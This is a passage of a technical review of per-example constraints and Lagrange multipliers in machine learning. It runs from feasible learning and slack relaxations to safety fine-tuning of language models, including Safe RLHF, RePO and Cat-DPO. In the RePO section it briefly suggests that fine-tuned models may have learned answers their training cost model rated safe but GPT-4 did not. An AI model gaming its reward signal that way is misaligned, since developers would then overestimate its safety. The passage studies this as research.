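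Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1,000 hardly affected MRR@10, which stayed between 0.737 and 0.743, and Hounie and colleagues conclude that the choice of $\alpha$ isn't critical. That seems right for the relevance constraint but not for the objective of favoring short passages. The average length of the top three passages rose from 67 to 73 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the same as for a model trained only for relevance, so a very large $\alpha$ nearly eliminated the preference for short passages.

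### Feasible learning: limits without an objective

Feasible learning drops the objective, so the multipliers are the only weights on the examples. An example whose loss never exceeds its limit never directly influences the model. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit above zero can reduce overfitting, since there is no reason to keep lowering a loss that is already acceptable. When they fitted high-degree polynomials to 20 noisy points from a cosine wave, average-loss training overfitted, while per-point limits gave a smoother curve.

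They tested the method on three larger tasks:

- **Photographs.** A network sorted CIFAR10 images into ten classes after training on 50,000 examples. A limit of 0.51 on the cross-entropy loss requires a probability of at least 60% for the correct class, and a limit of zero requires 100%.
- **Ages.** A network estimated people's ages from photographs, after training on 4,438 examples from a dataset called UTKFace. The loss is the squared error in standard deviations of age, so a limit of 0.02 allows an error of about 0.14 standard deviations.
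- **Preferences.** Two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 3B, learned from 12,859 examples to favor the better of two answers. The loss was direct preference optimization (DPO), which falls as a model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The table shows losses on test examples. The relaxed version allows violations but penalizes them. For photographs and ages, its columns show results for the penalty setting with the lowest maximum loss on the test set, which makes the relaxed version look somewhat better than it would in practice.

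| Task and limit | Average-loss training: mean | Average-loss training: largest | Feasible learning: mean | Feasible learning: largest | Relaxed version: mean | Relaxed version: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 0 | 0.298 | 12.8 | 0.332 | 16.1 | 0.309 | 7.2 |
| Photographs, 0.51 | 0.298 | 12.8 | 0.341 | 14.7 | 0.646 | 5.3 |
| Ages, 0 | 0.417 | 11.1 | 0.474 | 12.4 | 0.368 | 10.8 |
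| Ages, 0.02 | 0.417 | 11.1 | 0.399 | 15.1 | 0.387 | 9.7 |
| Preferences, Llama | 0.395 | 3.4 | – | – | 0.424 | 2.7 |
| Preferences, Zephyr | 0.402 | 7.4 | – | – | 0.457 | 5.4 |

The strict version did not work as intended. Its largest test loss was higher than that of average-loss training in all four comparisons, although one difference is within the variation between runs. It also exceeded its limits on the training data. With a limit of 0.51 on the photographs, its largest training loss was 5.4, compared with 2.4 for average-loss training.

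The likely reasons differ between the two tasks. On the photographs, average-loss training already fitted almost every training example, which left little for the multipliers to improve. The age data contained duplicate photographs with different recorded ages, so no model could meet a limit of zero on all of them. The multipliers on such examples can grow without end, and Ramirez and colleagues blame this for the poor results at that limit.

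The relaxed version reduced the largest losses on the photographs but did not improve accuracy, which was 93.2% with average-loss training and 92.8% and 92.5% with the relaxed version at the two limits. It made the model less confident in its worst mistakes. A loss of 12.8 means the correct class got a probability of about three in a million, and a loss of 5.3 means about one in 200. The difference matters if another system uses the probabilities, but much less if it uses only the chosen class.

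The preference results come closest to the expected trade-off. The largest loss fell by 21% for Llama and 28% for Zephyr, while the mean loss rose by 7% and 14%. Ramirez and colleagues didn't test how sensitive these results are to the settings, because training such models is expensive.

The relaxed problem can also be written without multipliers, as ordinary training on the square of the amount by which each loss exceeds its limit. The two forms have the same solution in theory, but on the photographs with a limit of zero, training on the squared excess reached an accuracy of only 87%. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to numerical problems, because squaring makes large losses very large and small ones very small.

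"Feasible Learning" presents its method as an alternative to average-loss training, not as a better method in general, and says that the right balance between examples depends on the application. It leaves open which statistical goals the method suits best. It also reports that choosing a good penalty for loosening the requirements in the relaxed version can take a lot of tuning.

The multipliers were useful for inspecting the training data. Some of the face photographs had a small final loss but a large multiplier, meaning that the network had taken a long time to fit them. A list of training losses would have missed these photographs, which included one of an unusually old person, a blurred one, and one of a person who appeared more than once with different recorded ages.

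### The coding-workflow experiment

Boero and colleagues minimized the average cross-entropy loss while also limiting the loss on each example. Their model predicts whether a workflow, a team of AI agents with assigned roles, will solve a given programming problem. The problems came from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval supplied far fewer training examples. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds.

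They tested one version with unlimited multipliers and another that capped them at 1, which amounts to a form of relaxation. With the cap, the results changed as follows compared with average-loss training:

| Source | Change in test loss | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (rarer) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

These percentages are relative, not percentage points. For example, a 10.0% gain would raise a HumanEval accuracy of 70% to 77%.

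The large rise in loss on MBPP had little effect on accuracy because it came mostly from examples that the model still classified correctly, but with less confidence. Boero and colleagues argue that extra confidence on such examples has little practical value. That is fair for yes-or-no predictions, but less convincing for ranking workflows by their chance of success, where less accurate probabilities could matter.

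Without the cap, nearly all test losses were below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct answer. The strict version therefore shortened the tail of high losses on new examples here, unlike in the photograph and age experiments. HumanEval examples received larger multipliers than MBPP examples, although the method doesn't use the source as a group label.

Each example already has a weight of 1 from the objective, so with multipliers capped at 1, its total weight can only vary between 1 and 2. A developer who knew the source of each problem might have got similar results by doubling the weight of HumanEval. The experiment compared the method only with average-loss training, so it doesn't show whether separate multipliers would work better than this simpler fix.

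### Cost in time and memory

Separate multipliers add almost nothing to the cost of a training step. The model computes each example's loss anyway, and the software can calculate the gradient of the weighted sum in a single pass, without storing a gradient for each example. On the re-ranking task, Hounie and colleagues measured these times for one pass through the training data:

| Method | Seconds per pass |
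|---|---|
| Training for relevance only | 942 ± 3 |
| Average constraint | 939 ± 36 |
| Fixed penalty | 931 ± 30 |
| Pointwise constraints | 910 ± 175 |
| Relaxed pointwise constraints | 888 ± 127 |

The measurements don't show that the pointwise methods were faster, because times varied too much between runs to detect a difference of a few percent in either direction. Some constraints do need extra computation. For example, an invariance requirement needs the model's output on both the original and the changed input.

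Memory is rarely a problem. At four bytes per number, 50,000 multipliers take up 200 kilobytes, and a billion would take up 4 gigabytes. They can stay in the computer's ordinary memory, since the graphics processor only needs the multipliers for the current minibatch. The data-loading software has to keep track of which example is which so that each one gets its own multiplier.

### Threshold, step size and repeat visits

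With cross-entropy, keeping an example's loss at or below $c$ guarantees the correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-c}$, so developers can choose the limit based on the probability they need. Any limit below about 0.69 ensures a probability above one half. If an example's loss stays above the limit and its multiplier keeps growing late in training, that is a reason to check the example's label before changing the limit.

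In one experiment, Hounie and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept those with the best validation accuracy. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but a threshold chosen for accuracy may differ from the one needed for safety.

The right step size for the multipliers depends on how often training visits each example. The last column of this table shows how large a multiplier would become if an example exceeded its limit by 1 on every visit.

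| Experiment | Passes through the data | Step size | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Ages | 150 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Preferences | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Re-ranking | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Small multipliers can work in feasible learning because they don't compete with an objective. If the objective gave every example a weight of 1, an additional 0.02 would hardly matter. Ramirez and colleagues found that a range of step sizes worked well, but that very small ones slowed training and very large ones made the results worse.

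Large multipliers on rare examples can make training uneven. In the two-group example, 1% of inputs have a multiplier of 40. With minibatches of 32, about 72% of batches would contain no rare inputs, and the rest would contain at least one, each with a total weight of 41. Larger batches would help. So would drawing rare examples more often and giving them smaller weights, which is similar to how Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler choose their training examples.

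The method also needs several passes through the data. If training sees each example only once, as is common when pretraining a language model on web text, each multiplier is updated once and never used again. Separate multipliers are therefore better suited to fine-tuning, where the dataset is small enough to go through many times.

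## What strict enforcement costs and when to relax it

Using a separate multiplier for each data point adds little computation, but meeting every constraint can make the model worse. Developers can limit the damage by relaxing some constraints, though the most damaging ones often apply to rare inputs, which may be the ones the developer wanted to protect.

### Four costs

The most obvious drawback of strict enforcement is a higher average loss, which rises faster as the limit gets tighter. In the two-group example, lowering the rare group's loss from 0.98 to 0.90 raises the average loss by 0.0017. Lowering it by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.42, raises the average by 0.037, about 20 times as much.

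Strict enforcement can also make common inputs worse for little gain elsewhere. Suppose the rare inputs are partly ambiguous, with a loss of $0.6 + 0.1\,(t-1)^2$, so that no model can get below 0.6. A limit of 0.65 on them requires $t = 0.293$, as the limit of 0.5 did before. The common loss again rises from almost zero to 0.086, but the rare loss now falls only from 0.70 to 0.65. Each rare input needs a multiplier of about 410 instead of 40, so a large multiplier doesn't mean that the constraint is worth enforcing.

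Some limits are impossible for any model to meet, such as a limit of zero error on the duplicate photographs in the age data. If one copy is labeled 30 and the other 50, the best compromise is to predict 40, which is ten years off for both.

Finally, strict enforcement can make training focus on wrong labels. Suppose the limit on the cross-entropy loss is 0.5. A good model might give a wrong label a probability of 1%, so the loss exceeds the limit by 4.1. On a rare but valid example, it might give the right answer a probability of 45%, so the loss exceeds the limit by 0.3. If there are equally many examples of each kind and these losses persist, the wrong labels end up with 93% of the combined multiplier weight.

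### Why multipliers can grow without limit

In the two-group example, the losses $t^2$ and $(t-1)^2$ always add up to at least 0.5. If the limit is 0.2 for both groups, the two violations add up to at least 0.1 for any $t$, so no model can make both zero. Each update changes a multiplier by the step size times the violation. The sum of a common input's multiplier and a rare input's multiplier therefore keeps rising, by at least 0.1 times the step size every round.

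Meanwhile, the objective keeps its weight of 1, so it gradually stops mattering. With small steps, $t$ drifts to about 0.45, where the loss is 0.201 for the common group and 0.304 for the rare group, both still above the limit. The average loss is then about 20 times its lowest possible value.

For neural networks, growing multipliers also make the training steps larger, which can make training unstable. On the age data with a limit of zero, the strict version that Ramirez and colleagues trained had a largest squared error of 0.87 on the training set, compared with 0.37 for average-loss training and 0.30 for a version that allowed violations but penalized them.

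### Slack variables

To handle mislabelled points in the support vector machine, Cortes and Vapnik gave each point its own allowance, now called a slack variable. In the form that is now standard, the problem is

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\xi}\; w\cdot w + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

A point with $\xi_i = 0$ meets the original requirement. A point with $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, and a point with $\xi_i$ above 1 is on the wrong side. The developer chooses $C$, the penalty per unit of slack.

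Hounie and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general relaxation. Each input gets slack $u(z) \ge 0$, and the developer chooses a price function $p$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta,z) + p(u(z))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f_\theta,z) \le c + u(z)\;\text{ for almost every } z$$

They prefer slack to a chance constraint because the penalty on slack grows with the size of the violation, while a chance constraint exempts some violations however large they are.

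### A linear price caps the multipliers

Let the price be $\gamma u$, so that every unit of slack costs the same. In the Lagrangian, the terms that involve the slack at one input are

$$\gamma u - \lambda u = (\gamma - \lambda)\,u$$

The developer picks $u$ to make this as small as possible. If $\lambda$ is below $\gamma$, the best choice is $u = 0$, and the term disappears. If $\lambda$ is above $\gamma$, the developer can lower the expression without limit by increasing the slack. The opponent, who wants the Lagrangian to be large, will therefore never choose a multiplier above $\gamma$. This leaves the original dual problem, with every multiplier restricted to between 0 and $\gamma$.

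Boero and colleagues prove this result for pointwise constraints. In practice, the software doesn't need to store any slack. It caps every multiplier at $\gamma$ after each update.

A constraint gets slack only if its multiplier has reached the cap, so a linear penalty on slack tends to relax only a few constraints. The penalty also limits the influence of any one example. In the support vector machine, a mislabelled point deep inside the other class has a multiplier of $C$, the same as a point that is only slightly out of place.

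### A quadratic price shrinks the multipliers

Now let the price be $\frac{\beta}{2}u^2$, so that each further unit of slack costs more than the last. The terms for one input are $\frac{\beta}{2}u^2 - \lambda u$, which are smallest at $u = \lambda/\beta$. Substituting this value gives

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)^2 - \lambda\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = -\frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

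The dual problem thus gains a penalty on large multipliers. If $v$ is the loss minus the limit, the slope with respect to $\lambda$ is now $v - \lambda/\beta$, and the update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \Big(1 - \frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)\lambda + \eta\,v\Big)$$

Every update first shrinks the old multiplier by a fixed fraction. If the violation stays constant, the multiplier settles at $\beta v$ instead of growing forever.

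The table follows one example with a constant violation of 0.5 and a step size of 1. The cap is 1, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Updates | No relaxation | Linear price (cap) | Quadratic price (shrinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |

With $\beta = 10$, a quadratic penalty would give a multiplier of 40 to a wrong label with a violation of 4, and a multiplier of 3 to a rare valid example with a violation of 0.3. A cap of 10 would limit the wrong label's multiplier to 10. The quadratic penalty keeps multipliers from growing without limit but still gives the most weight to the largest violations, so it seems better suited to cases where large violations are dangerous and the labels are clean.

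Feasible learning uses a quadratic price. Since it has no objective, the price multiplies the only quantity that training minimizes, and in theory its level makes no difference to the solution. In practice it made a large difference. These are the results on photographs with a limit of 0.51:

| Price $\beta$ | Shrinkage per update | Mean test loss | Largest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | 0 | 0.341 | 14.7 |
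| 1 | 0.01% | 0.345 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.346 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.380 | 10.7 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.646 | 5.3 |

The shrinkage column gives the step size divided by the price, and this ratio probably explains most of the result. At a price of 1, even the oldest part of a multiplier shrinks by only 2% over the 200 passes through the data, so the relaxation has little effect. At a price of 0.001, it shrinks by half in about seven passes. The average training loss at that price ended at 0.48, just under the limit, whereas the strict version reduced it to 0.014, far lower than required.

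When there is an objective, the penalty for relaxing the requirements sets the trade-off between them and the objective. On the re-ranking task, a relaxed version lowered MRR from 0.73 to 0.71, but a ranking score that penalizes long passages improved from 183 to 171 (lower is better).

### A noisy sine wave

In their sine-wave demonstration, Boero and colleagues minimize the fitted curve's total variation (the total distance it travels up and down) while requiring the curve to pass within a fixed distance of every sample. When they enforced all the constraints, the curve bent to reach the noisiest samples. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 let the curve miss a small fraction of the samples and stay smoother.

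A simple count suggests why this works. If a single noisy sample forces a bump in the curve, lowering the bump by one unit saves two units of travel, one on the way up and one on the way down. The slack costs 1.3, so the relaxation is worth it. If two samples support the same peak, lowering it by one unit requires slack at both, which costs 2.6, so the peak stays. (The count assumes a curve that can take any shape, which a polynomial can't quite do.)

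But the same arithmetic would flatten a real peak that happened to contain only one sample.

### How relaxation can fail the group it was meant to protect

Boero and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier at an input is the effect of that input's constraint on the objective, divided by the input's probability. A constraint can therefore have a large multiplier just because its input is rare. A cap on the multipliers relaxes only the constraints with the largest ones.

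In the two-group example, each rare input needs a multiplier of about 40 to meet the limit of 0.5. With a cap of 10, the rare group has a total weight of $0.01 \times (1 + 10) = 0.11$, which gives

$$t = \frac{0.11}{0.99 + 0.11} = 0.1$$

The rare group's loss is then $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$. Without any constraint it was 0.98, so the cap loses almost two-thirds of the improvement. All the slack goes to the rare group.

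The next table keeps the losses, the limit and the cap the same and changes only the size of the rare group.

| Share of rare inputs | Multiplier needed for a loss of 0.5 | Rare loss with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 40 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 413 | 0.98 |

A single cap enforces the requirement fully for the largest of these groups and hardly at all for the smallest. In the coding-workflow experiment, HumanEval accuracy improved even with a cap of 1, so a low cap doesn't always do this much harm. Still, anyone who uses a cap should check which inputs received the slack.

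### Why fitting odd-looking examples can be right

It is tempting to relax every example that looks odd, on the assumption that most of them are errors. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to be careful. He defines how far a training method memorizes the label of example $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

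If a model gets an example right 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.8.

Feldman's model of the data contains many kinds of input, some common and most rare. In a training set of $n$ examples, some kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about $1/n$ of all inputs, it will probably turn up again, and memorizing the one example will help. If it is far rarer, memorizing the example is useless. You can't tell from a single example which case applies, so a method that doesn't fit unusual examples will also lose the useful ones.

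He calculates the added error for 50,000 kinds of example whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 training examples, about 17% are the only example of their kind. Each of these that a method fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error rate, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With ten classes, a method that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

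The argument even applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, its recorded label is usually the best available guess, so a model should fit it. If many similar examples have a different label, the model can learn the right answer from them, and fitting the wrong label may do harm. The decision to fit a label should therefore depend on whether similar examples contradict it, not on how unusual the example looks.

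*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorized examples included outliers and wrong labels, which we would expect to be the least useful.

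They also found 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, that depended on particular training photographs. Of these, 1,298 depended significantly on just one. In most pairs, the test and training photographs looked alike. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety, memorization mattered much less, as the theory predicts.

Later work mostly supports the idea. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports the first tests on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites language studies as supporting evidence. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, 2023) describes artificial data on which a classifier that can memorize beats a linear one, though the margin narrows as rare kinds become less important. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*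 (2025) suggests that memorized examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

The survey warns that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory's settings match typical datasets. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how well a network can learn random labels, and finds no correlation between this measure and Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100. It argues that Feldman and Zhang's score partly measures generalization. For example, if a training set contains two nearly identical photographs, neither gets a high score, because the model can learn each one's label from the other.

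Feldman's theory is a reason to be careful with anything that stops a model from fitting rare examples, including a low cap. It isn't an argument for pointwise constraints, because it is about average error and ordinary networks already fit nearly all their training data. Feldman also notes that limiting memorization can disproportionately harm less frequent groups.

### Deciding which constraints to relax

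A developer can set different caps for different types of input. The derivation of the cap treats each input separately, so it still holds when each input has its own cap. In the two-group example, a cap of 50 for rare inputs and 10 for the rest would fully enforce the limit of 0.5 and still reduce the effect of wrong labels among the common inputs. The developer would need to know which inputs are in the rare group, and wrong labels in that group would also get the higher cap.

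When nobody knows the groups, someone can review the relaxed examples by hand. With a linear price the list is easy to produce, since it contains only examples whose multipliers have reached the cap. The face photographs with large multipliers in the age experiment would each call for a different response:

- An unusually old person is a valid rare case. It deserves a higher cap, and more examples like it would lower the multiplier it needs.
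- A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to meet the limit, so a looser limit for such images makes sense.
- Two photographs of the same person with different recorded ages probably include an error that someone should correct.

Ramirez and colleagues say that mislabelled examples tend to have large multipliers, but they didn't measure how many of the examples with the largest multipliers were mislabelled. In their experiment with two interlocking crescents of points, the large multipliers belonged to points near the boundary between the classes, which are hard to classify even with correct labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, repeats Feldman's point that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Reviewers can use multipliers to choose which examples to check, but they still have to check the labels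 themselves.

### Levelling down

Some people object to fairness requirements because they can make one group worse off without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong on 2% of patients in group A and 8% in group B, and group B's images come from an old scanner that makes a lower error rate impossible. The only way to equalize the error rates is to make more mistakes on group A.

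One reply is that a threshold requires good enough results for everyone, a standard philosophers call sufficiency, rather than equal results. A 10% limit on each group's error rate would leave this model unchanged. Ramirez and colleagues draw a similar contrast between feasible learning and minimizing the largest loss.

The reply works only if the model can meet the threshold. If the limit were 5%, which the model can't meet for group B, that group's multipliers would grow without bound, and training could level down again by increasing errors on group A without bringing group B within the limit. Relaxing group B's constraint prevents this, though a new scanner would help the patients more.

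Sufficiency also allows large gaps between people who are all within the limit. A lender that wrongly rejects 1% of creditworthy men and 4.9% of creditworthy women meets a 5% limit for both. If the gap itself is unjust, the developer needs a separate constraint on it.

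## Fine-tuning language models: constraints on each prompt and on the average

A chatbot should help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Developers often fine-tune a language model to be as helpful as possible while meeting a safety requirement, but the usual requirement limits only the average harm across all prompts. Researchers have since tried to enforce the requirement within each category of harm and on each prompt.

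### Safe RLHF

Most of this work starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior.

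With only one score, annotators must decide for themselves how to weigh a helpful answer against a harmless one. Safe RLHF asks about the two separately. A reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $R(x,y)$, and a cost model gives it a harm score $C(x,y)$, which is positive for unsafe answers and zero or negative for safe ones. The training problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le 0$$

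where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of the answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. As *BSO* (2026) describes, Safe RLHF enforces the constraint with an adaptive multiplier, a single number for all prompts.

### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a weakness they call safety compensation. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint on average cost, but the second answer is unsafe.

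Negative costs make this problem worse than in the earlier examples, where losses could not fall below zero. If the first answer became even safer, with a cost of −15, the second could have a cost of 15 without breaking the constraint. As in those examples, the single multiplier falls once the average constraint holds.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, but training that penalized each unsafe answer did.

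### More certainty about the average

Safe RLHF also gives no guarantee that the average cost will stay below the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. They train under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test the finished model on held-out prompts. If the $m$ test answers have an average cost $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the test computes

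$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large sample. The developer gets the model only if this upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the original model.

This accounts for uncertainty about the average but does not address safety compensation. If half of 1,000 test answers have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so the bound is about −2.1. The model passes easily even though 500 of its answers are unsafe. Testing the average of a score that is 1 for each unsafe answer and 0 for each safe one would instead limit the share of unsafe answers.

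*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) enforces an average limit without retraining the model. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. It sets $\lambda$ in advance, using a small set of prompts, so that the average cost meets the limit. The results came close to those of fine-tuning.

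The chosen answer can still be unsafe. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 4 scores 4, which beats the 3.5 of a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 and a cost of −1. A per-prompt rule would be simple to add at this stage, at least if the cost model is accurate. The system would discard every answer with a positive cost and refuse if none were left.

### A separate margin for each category of harm

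The *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, often used for safety training, distinguishes 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. A model can look safe on average across such a dataset but still be relatively unsafe in a few categories.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that gives each category its own safety margin. The margin becomes stricter while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and looser once the model improves, so it works much like a multiplier for that category. In tests on two language models against six other methods, Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories.

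This requirement applies to groups, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones within a category, and unlisted kinds of harm get no margin of their own.

### Penalizing only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. It replaces each cost $C$ with $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$, so every safe answer counts as zero, however safe it is. In the two-prompt example, the costs −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if practically all of them are zero, so requiring $\mathbb{E}[C^+] = 0$ means requiring practically every answer to be safe.

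RePO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\, C^+(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In each batch, the safe answers affect training only through their helpfulness, and the unsafe ones through both helpfulness and cost. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average of $C^+$. Since that average is never negative, $\lambda$ never falls, and Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control.

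The reformulation is exact only if $\lambda$ can grow without limit. Any finite $\lambda$ only penalizes the average violation. For example, suppose that helpfulness scores range from 0 to 10 and that some model is safe on every prompt. That model has no penalty, so (leaving aside the KL term) the best model's penalty is at most 10, the most it could gain in helpfulness. With $\lambda = 100$, its average violation is then at most 0.1. But an average of 0.1 still allows 2% of answers to violate the constraint by 5.

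For a fixed $\lambda$, RePO solves the pointwise-constrained problem with a linear penalty on slack, which caps every prompt's multiplier at $\lambda$. Prompts that need a larger multiplier, often the rare ones, can remain unsafe.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. They evaluated the answers separately with the cost model and with GPT-4.

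| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
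| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Llama fine-tuned with Safe RLHF is a clear example of safety compensation. Its average cost was far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 8.5% and kept the model's helpfulness, but it did not achieve safety on every prompt.

GPT-4 rated far fewer answers as safe than the cost model did. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, which may explain part of the gap. The cost model had also provided the training signal, so the language models may have learned to give answers that it rated as safe but GPT-4 did not.

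### A multiplier for each prompt

Hounie and colleagues go further and give every training example its own multiplier. They compare a fixed penalty, an average constraint, pointwise constraints, and pointwise constraints with a quadratic penalty on slack. The pointwise versions use the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. The three tasks are re-ranking search results, deciding when to call a tool, and refusing harmful requests.

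The table shows test results for three of the formulations. CVaR covers the worst 5% of constraint values, and lower is better throughout.

| Task | Quantity | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | CVaR | 105 ± 10 | 120 ± 23 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| | Average objective | 33 ± 5 | 42 ± 2 | 8.2 ± 0.02 |
| Tool calling | CVaR | 16 ± 5 | 18 ± 2 | 9.4 ± 0.8 |
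| | Average objective | 8.16 ± 0.04 | 7 ± 1 | 7.5 ± 0.5 |
| Refusals | CVaR | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.002 |
| | Average objective | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

Pointwise constraints gave a shorter tail in all three tasks. Hounie and colleagues also conclude that pointwise constraints gave a lower average objective than average constraints in all three, but in tool calling the objective was slightly higher, by an amount within the noise.

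With the same threshold, the average constraint is looser than the per-prompt constraints, so the best model under it can't have a worse objective. If the model trained under the average constraint does have a worse objective in an experiment, either the thresholds differed or training didn't find the best model.

### Re-ranking: shorter passages without losing relevance

In the re-ranking task described earlier, the thresholds did differ. The pointwise runs required the correct passage to outscore every other passage by 1 or 3 points, while the average runs required an average margin of 50 to 100 points.

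The scores have no fixed scale, and this exaggerates the difference in the tails. If a model doubles all its scores, the order of the passages stays the same but large violations roughly double. With a required average margin of 50, the constraint held with 59 points to spare on average, while the worst 5% of cases missed it by 112 points. The pointwise models used much smaller scores, so their violations were bound to be smaller in points. The ranking itself is a fairer comparison:

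| Method | MRR@10 | Average length of top three passages (tokens) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.740 | 73.6 | – |
| Fixed penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.394 | 43.5 | 224 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 0.594 | 62.2 | 112 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.619 | 71.5 | 21 |
| Average constraint, margin 60 | 0.543 | 48.0 | 119 |
| Average constraint, margin 100 | 0.637 | 64.2 | 145 |
| Pointwise, margin 3 | 0.743 | 67.0 | 1.5 |
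| Pointwise, margin 1 | 0.727 | 62.1 | 0.7 |
| Relaxed, price 10 | 0.706 | 58.8 | 1.8 |
| Relaxed, price 0.15 | 0.536 | 47.2 | 3.0 |

With pointwise constraints and a margin of 3, the passages were 9% shorter than with training for relevance alone, and the ranking was just as good. No average constraint or fixed penalty came close to achieving both. When the passages were very short (47 or 48 tokens), the relaxed version and the average constraint did about equally well.

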